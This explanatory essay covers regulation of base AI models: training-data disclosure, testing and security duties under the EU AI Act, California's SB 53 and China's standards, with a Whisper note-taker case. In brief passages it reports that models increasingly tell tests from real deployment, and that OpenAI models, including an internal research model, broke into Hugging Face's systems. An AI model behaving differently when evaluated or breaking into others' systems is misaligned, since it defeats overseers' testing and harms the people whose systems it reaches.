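# Training-data, testing and security rules for base AI models as a way to make the applications built on them safer

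## What is the argument for regulating base models?

A base model is a general-purpose AI model, in the form its developer releases, that other people build on. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A few companies train such models, and many more turn them into products such as customer-service chatbots, hiring tools and software that writes up medical appointments. EU law calls a base model a "general-purpose AI model", and many researchers prefer "foundation model".

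A government that wants products built on base models to be safe can regulate the companies that sell and use the products, the companies that train the models, or both. The argument for regulating base models is that at least some of the legal duties belong with the companies that train them. If a developer has to disclose its training data, test the model, protect it from theft and tampering, and tell customers where it fails, every product that runs on the model should become safer at once. Whether this holds depends a good deal on how the products are made.

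### How a base model becomes a product

A company that wants to sell a clinical note-taker, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's record, will almost certainly not train its own model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. So the company buys access to a model that someone else has trained.

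By then, that other company, the upstream developer, has done most of the computing. It first collected and cleaned a huge amount of text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. Then came pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting a missing or following piece of each, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections (its "weights") to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tuned the model, training it further on smaller datasets to change its behaviour or fit it to a task. One common method rewards the answers that human reviewers prefer. (Engineers sometimes reserve the words "base model" for the pretrained model before fine-tuning.) Finally, the developer released the model, either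 by selling access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or by publishing the weights so that anyone can run and modify them (an "open-weights" release).

At this point the note-taker company, a downstream developer, takes over. It may fine-tune the model again, on recorded consultations. It then adds a microphone feed, instructions on how to lay out a note, perhaps a filter for suspicious output, and a screen on which the doctor corrects and approves the draft. A hospital buys and uses the finished product, which is called the application, and the company collects the doctors' corrections and issues updates.

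*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the downstream side more finely, into fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The note-taker company is both fine-tuner and integrator, and the hospital is the deployer. One large technology company can also hold every role. Real supply chains are messier than any such scheme. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, found them already more complex than the EU's law assumes.

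A real case follows this pattern closely. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the US, built a note-taker on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and fine-tuned it on medical language. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool by October 2024. Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Whisper is known to sometimes output sentences that nobody spoke, and in one recording it produced a medication that does not exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics". Whisper only handles speech, so it is much narrower than the models EU lawmakers had in mind and may well fall outside their definition, but OpenAI and Nabla divided the work in the way the argument describes.

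### Four kinds of duty

Proposals for regulating base models differ in detail, but the duties in them are mostly of four kinds.

- **Documentation.** The developer writes down how it built and tested the model, what the model can do and where it fails, and gives this to regulators and to downstream developers.
- **Training-data disclosure.** The developer describes the data on which it trained the model, in public or to a regulator.
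- **Safety evaluation.** The developer, or an outside expert, tests whether the model can or will do something harmful.
- **Security.** The developer protects the model and the machines that hold it against theft and tampering.

Good documentation might warn the note-taker company that fabricated text tends to appear during background noise and pauses, which are common in consultations. Software developers told Burke and Schellmann that this is where they had found it in Whisper's output. Data disclosure could show whether the training recordings included much medical speech, or many speakers with the accents of the hospital's patients. Before anyone sells the model to a hospital, an evaluation could measure how often it fabricates text. Security is the least visible of the four measures to a customer, but a tampered model could corrupt the notes of every clinic that relies on it.

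### The argument, premise by premise

Advocates seldom lay the argument out in steps. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. Few companies train base models, and many companies build on them.
2. A base model's flaws and safeguards pass into the applications built on it.
3. Some problems only the upstream developer can see or fix.
4. Legal duties change what upstream developers do.
5. Regulators can check whether developers comply, and can enforce the rules when they do not.

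If all five hold, duties on a few companies make many products safer. All five are empirical claims about markets, software and institutions, so evidence could count against any of them. They also depend on one another. If a model's flaws disappear during fine-tuning, an upstream test for those flaws does not help the patient, however honestly the developer runs it. A careless developer can file the right documents and change nothing if nobody can check compliance.

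The best-supported part of the argument, at least for the most capable models, is that few companies develop base models and many others build on them. The fixed cost of training pushes the market towards concentration, according to *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, says that only "a handful of companies" develop the riskiest class of models. The cost of training also explains why so many others build on each model, since developers can recover it only if the model serves many uses, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out. However, developers can now train a smaller model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one, which is known as distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case in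 which this kind of fine-tuning cost about $10,000. Distillation does not add companies at the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it does add many makers of modified models, and a rule written for a handful of developers may miss them.

The argument for regulating base models rests mainly on inheritance, the persistence of a base model's flaws or safeguards in the applications built on it. The best-known statement of this premise is *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University. They observed that almost all leading language software had come to derive from a few models, such as Google's BERT. They noted that any improvement to those models could benefit the whole field immediately, but also saw a single point of failure, because "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted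 models". Shared flaws can also affect the same person repeatedly. A patient whose accent is misunderstood by one clinic's note-taking software may fare better at the next clinic if the two products use unrelated models, but may meet the same error at every clinic if all the products run on one model.

"Blindly inherited by all" is a strong claim, and later work defines the idea in a way that leaves more room. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) writes the harm as a function:

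$$CI = g\left(D_{down},\ f(D_{up}, M, A_{up}),\ A_{down}\right)$$

The inner part, *f*, is the pretrained model, which results from the pretraining data *D_up*, the model *M* and the pretraining method *A_up*. The outer part, *g*, is the harm that appears after someone adapts the model with their own data *D_down* and method *A_down*. In the example, *D_down* would be the recorded consultations. The harm therefore depends on both pretraining and adaptation. Depending on how suitable the downstream developer's data is, adaptation might reduce an inherited flaw, make it worse or add another. How much of a flaw remains in practice can only be determined by measurement.

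The medical evidence shows how hard that measurement is. Computer scientists found 187 fabrications in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets transcribed by Whisper, roughly one per seventy snippets, and judged nearly 40% of them harmful or concerning. Those figures describe the base model. Nobody outside Nabla can say how many fabrications reached its medical notes, because Nabla's tool erased the original audio. Xi's *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (2026) summarised a comparison of two AI note-takers, both of which still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test of three commercial products on 142 consultations. In one scripted scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. The error could have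 come from the base model or from the product's own instructions for summarising, and readers cannot tell which because the researchers anonymised the products.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, a 2023 statement by an advocacy group, makes the fullest case about what downstream developers can see and fix. It concedes that application developers can reduce factual mistakes, but says they cannot govern the training data or, by themselves, test the underlying model for predictability or security. Downstream developers often cannot see the training data because upstream developers keep it secret, and a disclosure rule could change that. But even a customer who knows everything about the training data cannot repeat the pretraining, and can only catch errors in the model's output. Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, and it told Healthcare IT News, in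 *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, that it detected wrong content from those edits and from user feedback. The missing audio again weakened this check. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," said William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer. But Nabla itself chose to erase the audio, and no duty on OpenAI would have reversed that decision.

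The Whisper case also shows the limits of disclosure duties. OpenAI had already published the sort of warning that a documentation rule would require, advising against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where inaccuracy could do serious damage. Hospitals adopted Whisper-based tools anyway. A duty to disclose a limitation therefore helps only if someone building on or using the model has a reason to act on it, or if having to write the limitation down pushes the developer to remove it. Duties to test and secure a model depend less on how others respond, because they require the developer itself to act.

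The least certain part of the argument is that regulators can check whether a base model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. It also says that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model with good test results is safe.

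### Who should pay for a hidden fault

Another argument for the same rules is financial, and partly about fairness. If the law regulates only applications, the note-taker company is responsible for every error in its product, including errors that come from training data it has never seen. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 article on the OECD's AI policy website, described this problem in the EU's original draft. A downstream company that gave a model a specific purpose would have been fully accountable for choices made during the model's design, with penalties of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while the upstream developer "would evade any responsibilities". Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, added in November 2023 that small firms might be legally required to fix flaws they had no means of fixing.

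Another argument for regulating base models is that one upstream test can replace many duplicate ones. In a hypothetical example, 500 small companies build on one model, and each spends €50,000 testing it for the same defect, for a total of €25 million. If the upstream developer could find the defect with a single €2 million test, that would save €23 million. The saving covers only the duplicated work, because a hospital product still needs testing on hospital speech. The upstream developer may also pass its costs on in the price.

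In *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation*, Leicht (2023) and Dominik Hermle argued that regulating base models would serve European interests. They expected that Europe would most likely have no globally competitive base-model developers and would remain home to downstream companies, so upstream rules would place far fewer burdens on European firms. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* claimed that more than 45,000 digital small and medium-sized enterprises supported including base models in the law. The economic argument depends on a forecast, because if Europe did produce strong base-model developers, the rules would apply to them too. New companies may also be unable to bear a burden that large ones can. *A law for foundation models*, which favoured upstream duties, warned that applying them to every developer would entrench OpenAI,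 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and proposed limiting them to the most capable models.

### How the EU came to regulate base models

The EU's AI Act became the main test of these arguments. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI by use rather than by model. It banned some uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones and asked for transparency in certain others. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk. Suppliers of pretrained models only had to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that used them. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, explains that the drafters mostly had single-task models in mind, such as image classifiers. Their approach came from product-safety law, which works well for products with one purpose, such as toasters.

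The member states, negotiating in the Council, acted first, but their changes were limited. In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The French presidency added a section on it in 2022. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, the Council agreed under the Czech presidency to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, with the details to follow. A developer could still avoid these requirements by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service.

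The European Parliament was slower and so had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 added a new Article 28b, which would require developers of base models, whatever the models' use, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test their models, and document them for downstream companies. *A law for foundation models* illustrated the plan with a hiring tool built on GPT-4. OpenAI would answer for the model, the software company for the hiring tool, and the city that bought it for how it was used, while a job applicant would have a right to an explanation. Parliament also wanted to protect small firms from unfair take-it-or-leave-it contract terms, according to CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023).

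Negotiations broke down in November 2023 over binding rules for base models. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal position paper against such rules on 18 November. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, and that the law should therefore regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The three countries also had economic worries, particularly for two young European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The case for regulating uses has real support, including in the Stanford work that popularised the inheritance argument, where Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that the social impact of a specific system is easier to reason about than that of a model with countless possible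 uses.

The three governments wanted every developer to publish a "model card", a short document that sets out a model's capabilities, limits and test results, and they accepted that information had to reach downstream companies. They rejected "un-tested norms", stricter rules for a top tier of models, and any sanctions at the outset, preferring to rely on codes of conduct. So the dispute was largely about whether developers would behave differently without binding law. The Future of Life Institute thought they would not, and pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. It added that model cards were already common in the industry.

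The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. All developers of base models would have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Developers of "systemic-risk" models, the most capable class, would also have to evaluate and secure their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Proposals during the talks had ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. Kutterer expected any such threshold to become less useful as smaller models improved, but she also thought the rules burdened few companies and would benefit everyone who built on their models. The three governments failed to prevent the two tiers and the binding duties, but the deal kept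 codes as a way for developers to show that they comply.

Lawmakers included the practical part of the inheritance argument in the final text. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101* page, base models "may form the basis for a range of downstream systems", and the companies that build those systems need to understand the models. The duties on base-model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, alongside the older rules on uses. A note-taker company can therefore be entitled to information from its supplier, and it has a full set of duties of its own if its product counts as high-risk.

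## What must developers of base models do today?

The EU and California now mostly require base-model developers to provide information. Some of it goes to the public, some to companies that build on the model, and some only to a regulator. Who receives it matters for product safety because a company that makes a clinical note-taker, for example, can act only on the information it gets.

Both laws have two levels of requirements. In the EU, the upper level applies to systemic-risk models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier developers whose revenues, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year, as the National Law Review explains. A company that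 has never trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold has no obligations under SB 53, however good its models are.

### What the public receives

Any company that places a base model on the EU market has to publish a training-data summary, and open-source developers are not exempt. The European Commission, which wrote the mandatory template, divides it into three parts:

- **General information:** who made the model, which types of content went into it (text, audio, video and so on), and how much of each, in broad size ranges.
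- **Data sources:** public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the internet, data from the company's own users, and synthetic data, which other AI models generate.
- **Processing:** steps that bear on people's legal rights, such as the removal of illegal content.

Developers must give the most detail about scraped material. They name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the collection period, describe the content and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For 2 million scraped domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one 1,000.

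Developers must publish the summary by the day the model enters the EU market. A developer that keeps training the model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes its content. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve.

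The Commission designed the template mainly for people with legal rights in the data, above all copyright holders, although it also mentions consumer protection and non-discrimination. Product safety is at best a side benefit. The note-taker company could learn from a well-completed summary that its supplier used audio, roughly how much, and which large public datasets it drew on. The template has no field for the number of hours of medical speech or for the speakers' accents.

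California also has a training-data rule, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post documentation about the data they used to train it. The statute lists twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It has no compute threshold, and it also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, such as by fine-tuning it. On paper, both the note-taker company and its supplier would therefore owe a disclosure. But the statute doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so software sold only to hospitals may be exempt.

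SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A California State Assembly analysis acknowledges that the bill prescribes little. Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

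SB 53's definition also fits the inheritance argument only loosely. A transcription model that invents medications could harm many patients, one at a time, without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits better. It covers serious effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. The value chain is the line of companies from the model's developer to the final product, so the definition itself includes inheritance.

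### What customers receive

Of these laws, only the EU's requires separate documents for downstream developers. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended to July 2026, base-model developers must give companies that intend to build on a model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to comply with their own duties. An annex lists the minimum: the tasks the developer intends the model for, the acceptable-use policy, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The developer must keep this information up to date.

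Only companies that build the model into a product have this right. A hospital that uses the note-taker does not, so it depends on what the note-taker company passes on. The right also does not override trade secrets, and a developer could cite trade secrecy to withhold the details its customers most want.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the customer documentation or the regulator's file, unless the model carries systemic risk. This makes some sense because anyone can download and test such a model, but a small company may lack the skills to do so, and testing does not reveal what went into the model's training. The company would then have only the public summary and whatever else the developer chose to write.

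Under California's SB 53, customers get the same transparency report as everyone else. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, which helps product companies somewhat. The law does not require the developer to answer customers' questions.

### What regulators receive

Every base-model developer in the EU must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must give the file to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but otherwise nobody outside the company reads it. Officials who receive the file must keep its contents confidential.

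Developers of systemic-risk models must do considerably more. They must notify the Commission that they have such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. RGPD's *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. A table in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) also lists an adequate level of cybersecurity. Unlike the duties above, which mostly involve documentation, these require the developer to change the model or its surroundings.

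The Act leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The Code has three chapters. *Transparency* supplies a documentation form that marks which items go to the AI Office, which to national authorities and which to customers. *Copyright* commits signatories to respect machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web, and to give rightsholders a way to complain.

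*Safety and Security*, by far the longest chapter, applies only to systemic-risk models. A signatory sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept, tests each model against them, and reports the results to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. Commitment 8 also requires signatories to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for assigning them, because this measure seemed to need the most clarification.

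The Code's deadlines for incident reports range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. California generally allows fifteen days, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to LexBlog.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the second and third states, after California, to enact laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which does not take effect until 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

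SB 53 follows a philosophy of "trust but verify", according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. So far, California has legislated less on verification than on companies' own practices and disclosures. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no state law requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates state-approved auditors whom companies may, but need not, hire, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors from 2029. California also has no law setting a standard that a model must meet before release.

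This may change soon. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state-set standards, compulsory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. The recommendations are not law, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on them from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

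The US federal arrangement is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give officials access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The White House has since announced its framework for evaluating these models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An October 2026 article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, because officials had also used export controls to hold models back. The note-taker company gets nothing usable from this arrangement because it cannot see what the government tests for.

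### China's pass marks

Unlike the EU and California, China sets numerical thresholds for training data and for models' answers. These first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in early 2024. Companies use it to assess themselves before they register a generative AI service for the public.

The assessment begins with the training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the 31 risks that the document lists. Software then screens a sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. A company must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

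To test the model's answers, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the replies must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

Many of the 31 risks are political, such as content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". Others concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The last group covers inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services, with medical information listed as an example, so it would include an invented antibiotic.

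A sample of 4,000 documents is large enough to estimate how common a problem is. If the true rate is 4%, the estimate would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of it. But the sample is nearly useless for finding something rare. If an attacker had planted 250 documents among a billion, the reviewers would have about one chance in a thousand of drawing any of them.

TC260-003 also contained the most direct base-model rule in any of these texts. A company that built its service on someone else's base model had to choose one that the authorities had registered. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025 and appears to keep the sampling method and pass marks but omit the rule on registered models. If so, China now mainly checks the service, and checks the base model only through the service provider's self-assessment.

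### Which models the laws cover

EU and American lawmakers sort base models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training.

| Training operations | Law | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, Commission guidelines | A model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose AI model |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk |
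| 10^26 | California, SB 53 | The model is a "frontier model" |

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which puts it just below the EU's systemic-risk line and more than ten times below California's.

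In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the top class. The developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can place a model that used less compute in that class because of its capabilities. California's threshold is firm. It counts compute from the first training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

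A downstream developer that changes a model may itself count as a base-model developer. Before the Commission clarified this, the law firm Taylor Wessing thought someone who fine-tuned a model into a new one would probably count. But under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the modifier counts only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, or a third of the relevant EU threshold if it cannot find out that figure. Suppose the note-taker company fine-tunes the 100-billion-weight model above on a billion tokens of consultations. That takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. A third of the original model's compute is 3 × 10^24 operations, about 5,000 times more, so the company would not count.

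Very few fine-tuners will reach that threshold. One that does has to document only its own changes, and its training-data summary lists only the data it added. This spares small companies from duties they could not meet. But under the compute test, a change that takes little compute counts as minor, even though a short fine-tuning run can alter a model's behaviour a good deal.

### Do the thresholds find the most capable models?

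In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on social media that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that some had used far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes training after pretraining, so it is roughly comparable with California's count.

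A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" in California, and SB 53 requires no transparency report for it. Anthropic very probably remains a frontier developer, since training one model above that threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guessed that the company's strongest public models exceeded it. So the threshold still seems to cover the right companies, but it misses many of their capable models. It may well miss the ones that matter most to customers, because a product company often has reason to buy a cheaper model than its supplier's largest.

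McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some strong models, and that reliance on it had meant the rules did not cover a serious incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the advice somewhat easier to trust, though Anthropic's large revenues also let it bear compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

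The EU's threshold is already 10^25 operations, which fits today's models better, but any fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Nesov's estimates show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a leading model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and this year's new methods make training about three times as efficient. A model of the same quality would then need only 10^26. A second year of similar gains would reduce that to roughly 3 × 10^25, and a third to about the EU's threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, but McCandlish also attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

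One reason to still count compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and the criteria it must weigh include predictability and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Compute does badly on the second criterion because laboratories usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had estimated 3 × 10^26 for one family of Claude models, but revised the figure sharply downwards after Anthropic's disclosure.

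Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is one possible substitute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A threshold based on loss alone would therefore leave out much of what makes current models useful or dangerous. A combination of measures seems more promising to me than any single number. Regulators could use compute to identify the companies early and capability tests to decide which of their models need the heavier duties.

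### Models kept inside the company

Some of the most capable models have no customers. Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the latest scores well above anything the company sells, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Unreleased models can still do harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model" (Andrš, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026).

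Under EU law, developers' duties begin when a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models still in research, development or prototyping, but Andrš warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. The Act's recitals treat a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, except when the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Much may therefore depend on how the model is used. A model that writes the code or training data for a future commercial model is arguably essential to a product, and its flaws could reach customers who never used it through that training data.

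California's duties explicitly begin when a model is trained rather than when it is sold. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law, so customers and the public do not see them.

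### The EU's staggered timetable

The AI Act's first bans on particular uses took effect in February 2025, followed by its rules for base models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk applications, such as software that sorts job applications, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

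For at least sixteen months, then, upstream developers face enforceable duties while the makers of high-risk products do not yet face theirs. This weakens the documentation duty in particular, because Article 53 exists partly to help downstream companies meet their own obligations, and the main obligations for high-risk products have not begun. As the Whisper case showed, a document alone may change little. If a note-taker counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, its maker would have until August 2028 to comply. Until then, the maker could hold a full account of the base model's weaknesses and no high-risk rule would require it to act, although medical-device and data-protection law would still apply.

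## Would rules on applications alone be enough?

The EU now enforces its rules on base models before its main rules on high-risk products. Some critics wanted no binding rules for base models. They argue that if the law makes a clinical note-taker safe, it hardly matters which model runs inside it. The company that sells the note-taker knows what the software is for, who uses it and what a mistake could do to a patient, while the base model's developer, which sells the same model to law firms and games studios, knows very little of this.

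While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Google took roughly the position that rules on applications alone would be enough, and several legal scholars and computer scientists have defended versions of it. The case is strong if the base model's developer behaves the same way whatever the law requires of its customers, but economists and computer scientists have good reason to doubt that it would.

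### Harm depends on the use

Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment, but their text might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document. An honest colleague could send the same words. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, conclude that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous sites. A propagandist could also misuse a model that refused to write anything false, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context himself.

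Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, whereas a note-taker inventing a medication is an accident. They think their argument applies to accidents too, but less strongly. They also accept that it makes sense to study models when people rely on them too heavily for medical or legal advice. They want developers to train models to refuse to produce outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Cullen O'Keefe's short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), is closer to their position than the titles suggest. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

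The risk of accidents also depends on context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Researchers found that Whisper fabricated text in one of every seventy audio snippets. That rate might be a nuisance in software that captions holiday videos but dangerous in software that records doses. A test of the base model can measure the rate, but it can't show which of these products the model will be used in.

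### What a rule for every use leaves out

Older AI laws could cover many sectors at once because the systems they covered did similar work. Software that screens job applicants, borrowers or tenants helps someone make a decision about a person, so it raises the same worries about discrimination and lack of explanation in each sector. A base model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code, which raise different worries about unsuitable content, leaked client secrets and security holes.

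Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a rule for the model has to ignore the details that make each use risky. The uses mostly share technical properties, such as the model's size or the compute used to train it. These properties are easy for lawmakers to measure but are poor guides to harm, and rules based on them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". California's SB 53 is open to this criticism because it lets developers decide how to manage catastrophic risks.

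Testing has a similar problem because a base model has no defined task. Evaluators can check a hiring tool against its task and a known range of inputs, but they test a base model's general abilities, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like real work. Wang and colleagues would instead regulate uses and their effects, and look for safeguards along the whole "risk chain" of a use, including safeguards unrelated to AI.

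In October 2023, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google objected to using size as a measure of risk. It argued that millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks, while a model with few users could have serious consequences if those users made decisions in critical sectors. Google also described two models that a compute threshold would treat alike because they took the same amount of compute to train, although only one developer had checked its data for bias and errors and kept testing the model after release.

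This is a good objection to compute thresholds but a poor one to upstream duties, because one of Google's two models was safer thanks to work its developer did before any customer used it. Google's proposal was also partly upstream. It suggested a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models and tests of what those models can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It wanted the law itself to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. Google also had a commercial interest in this approach, because it sells base models and many of the duties would have fallen on its customers.

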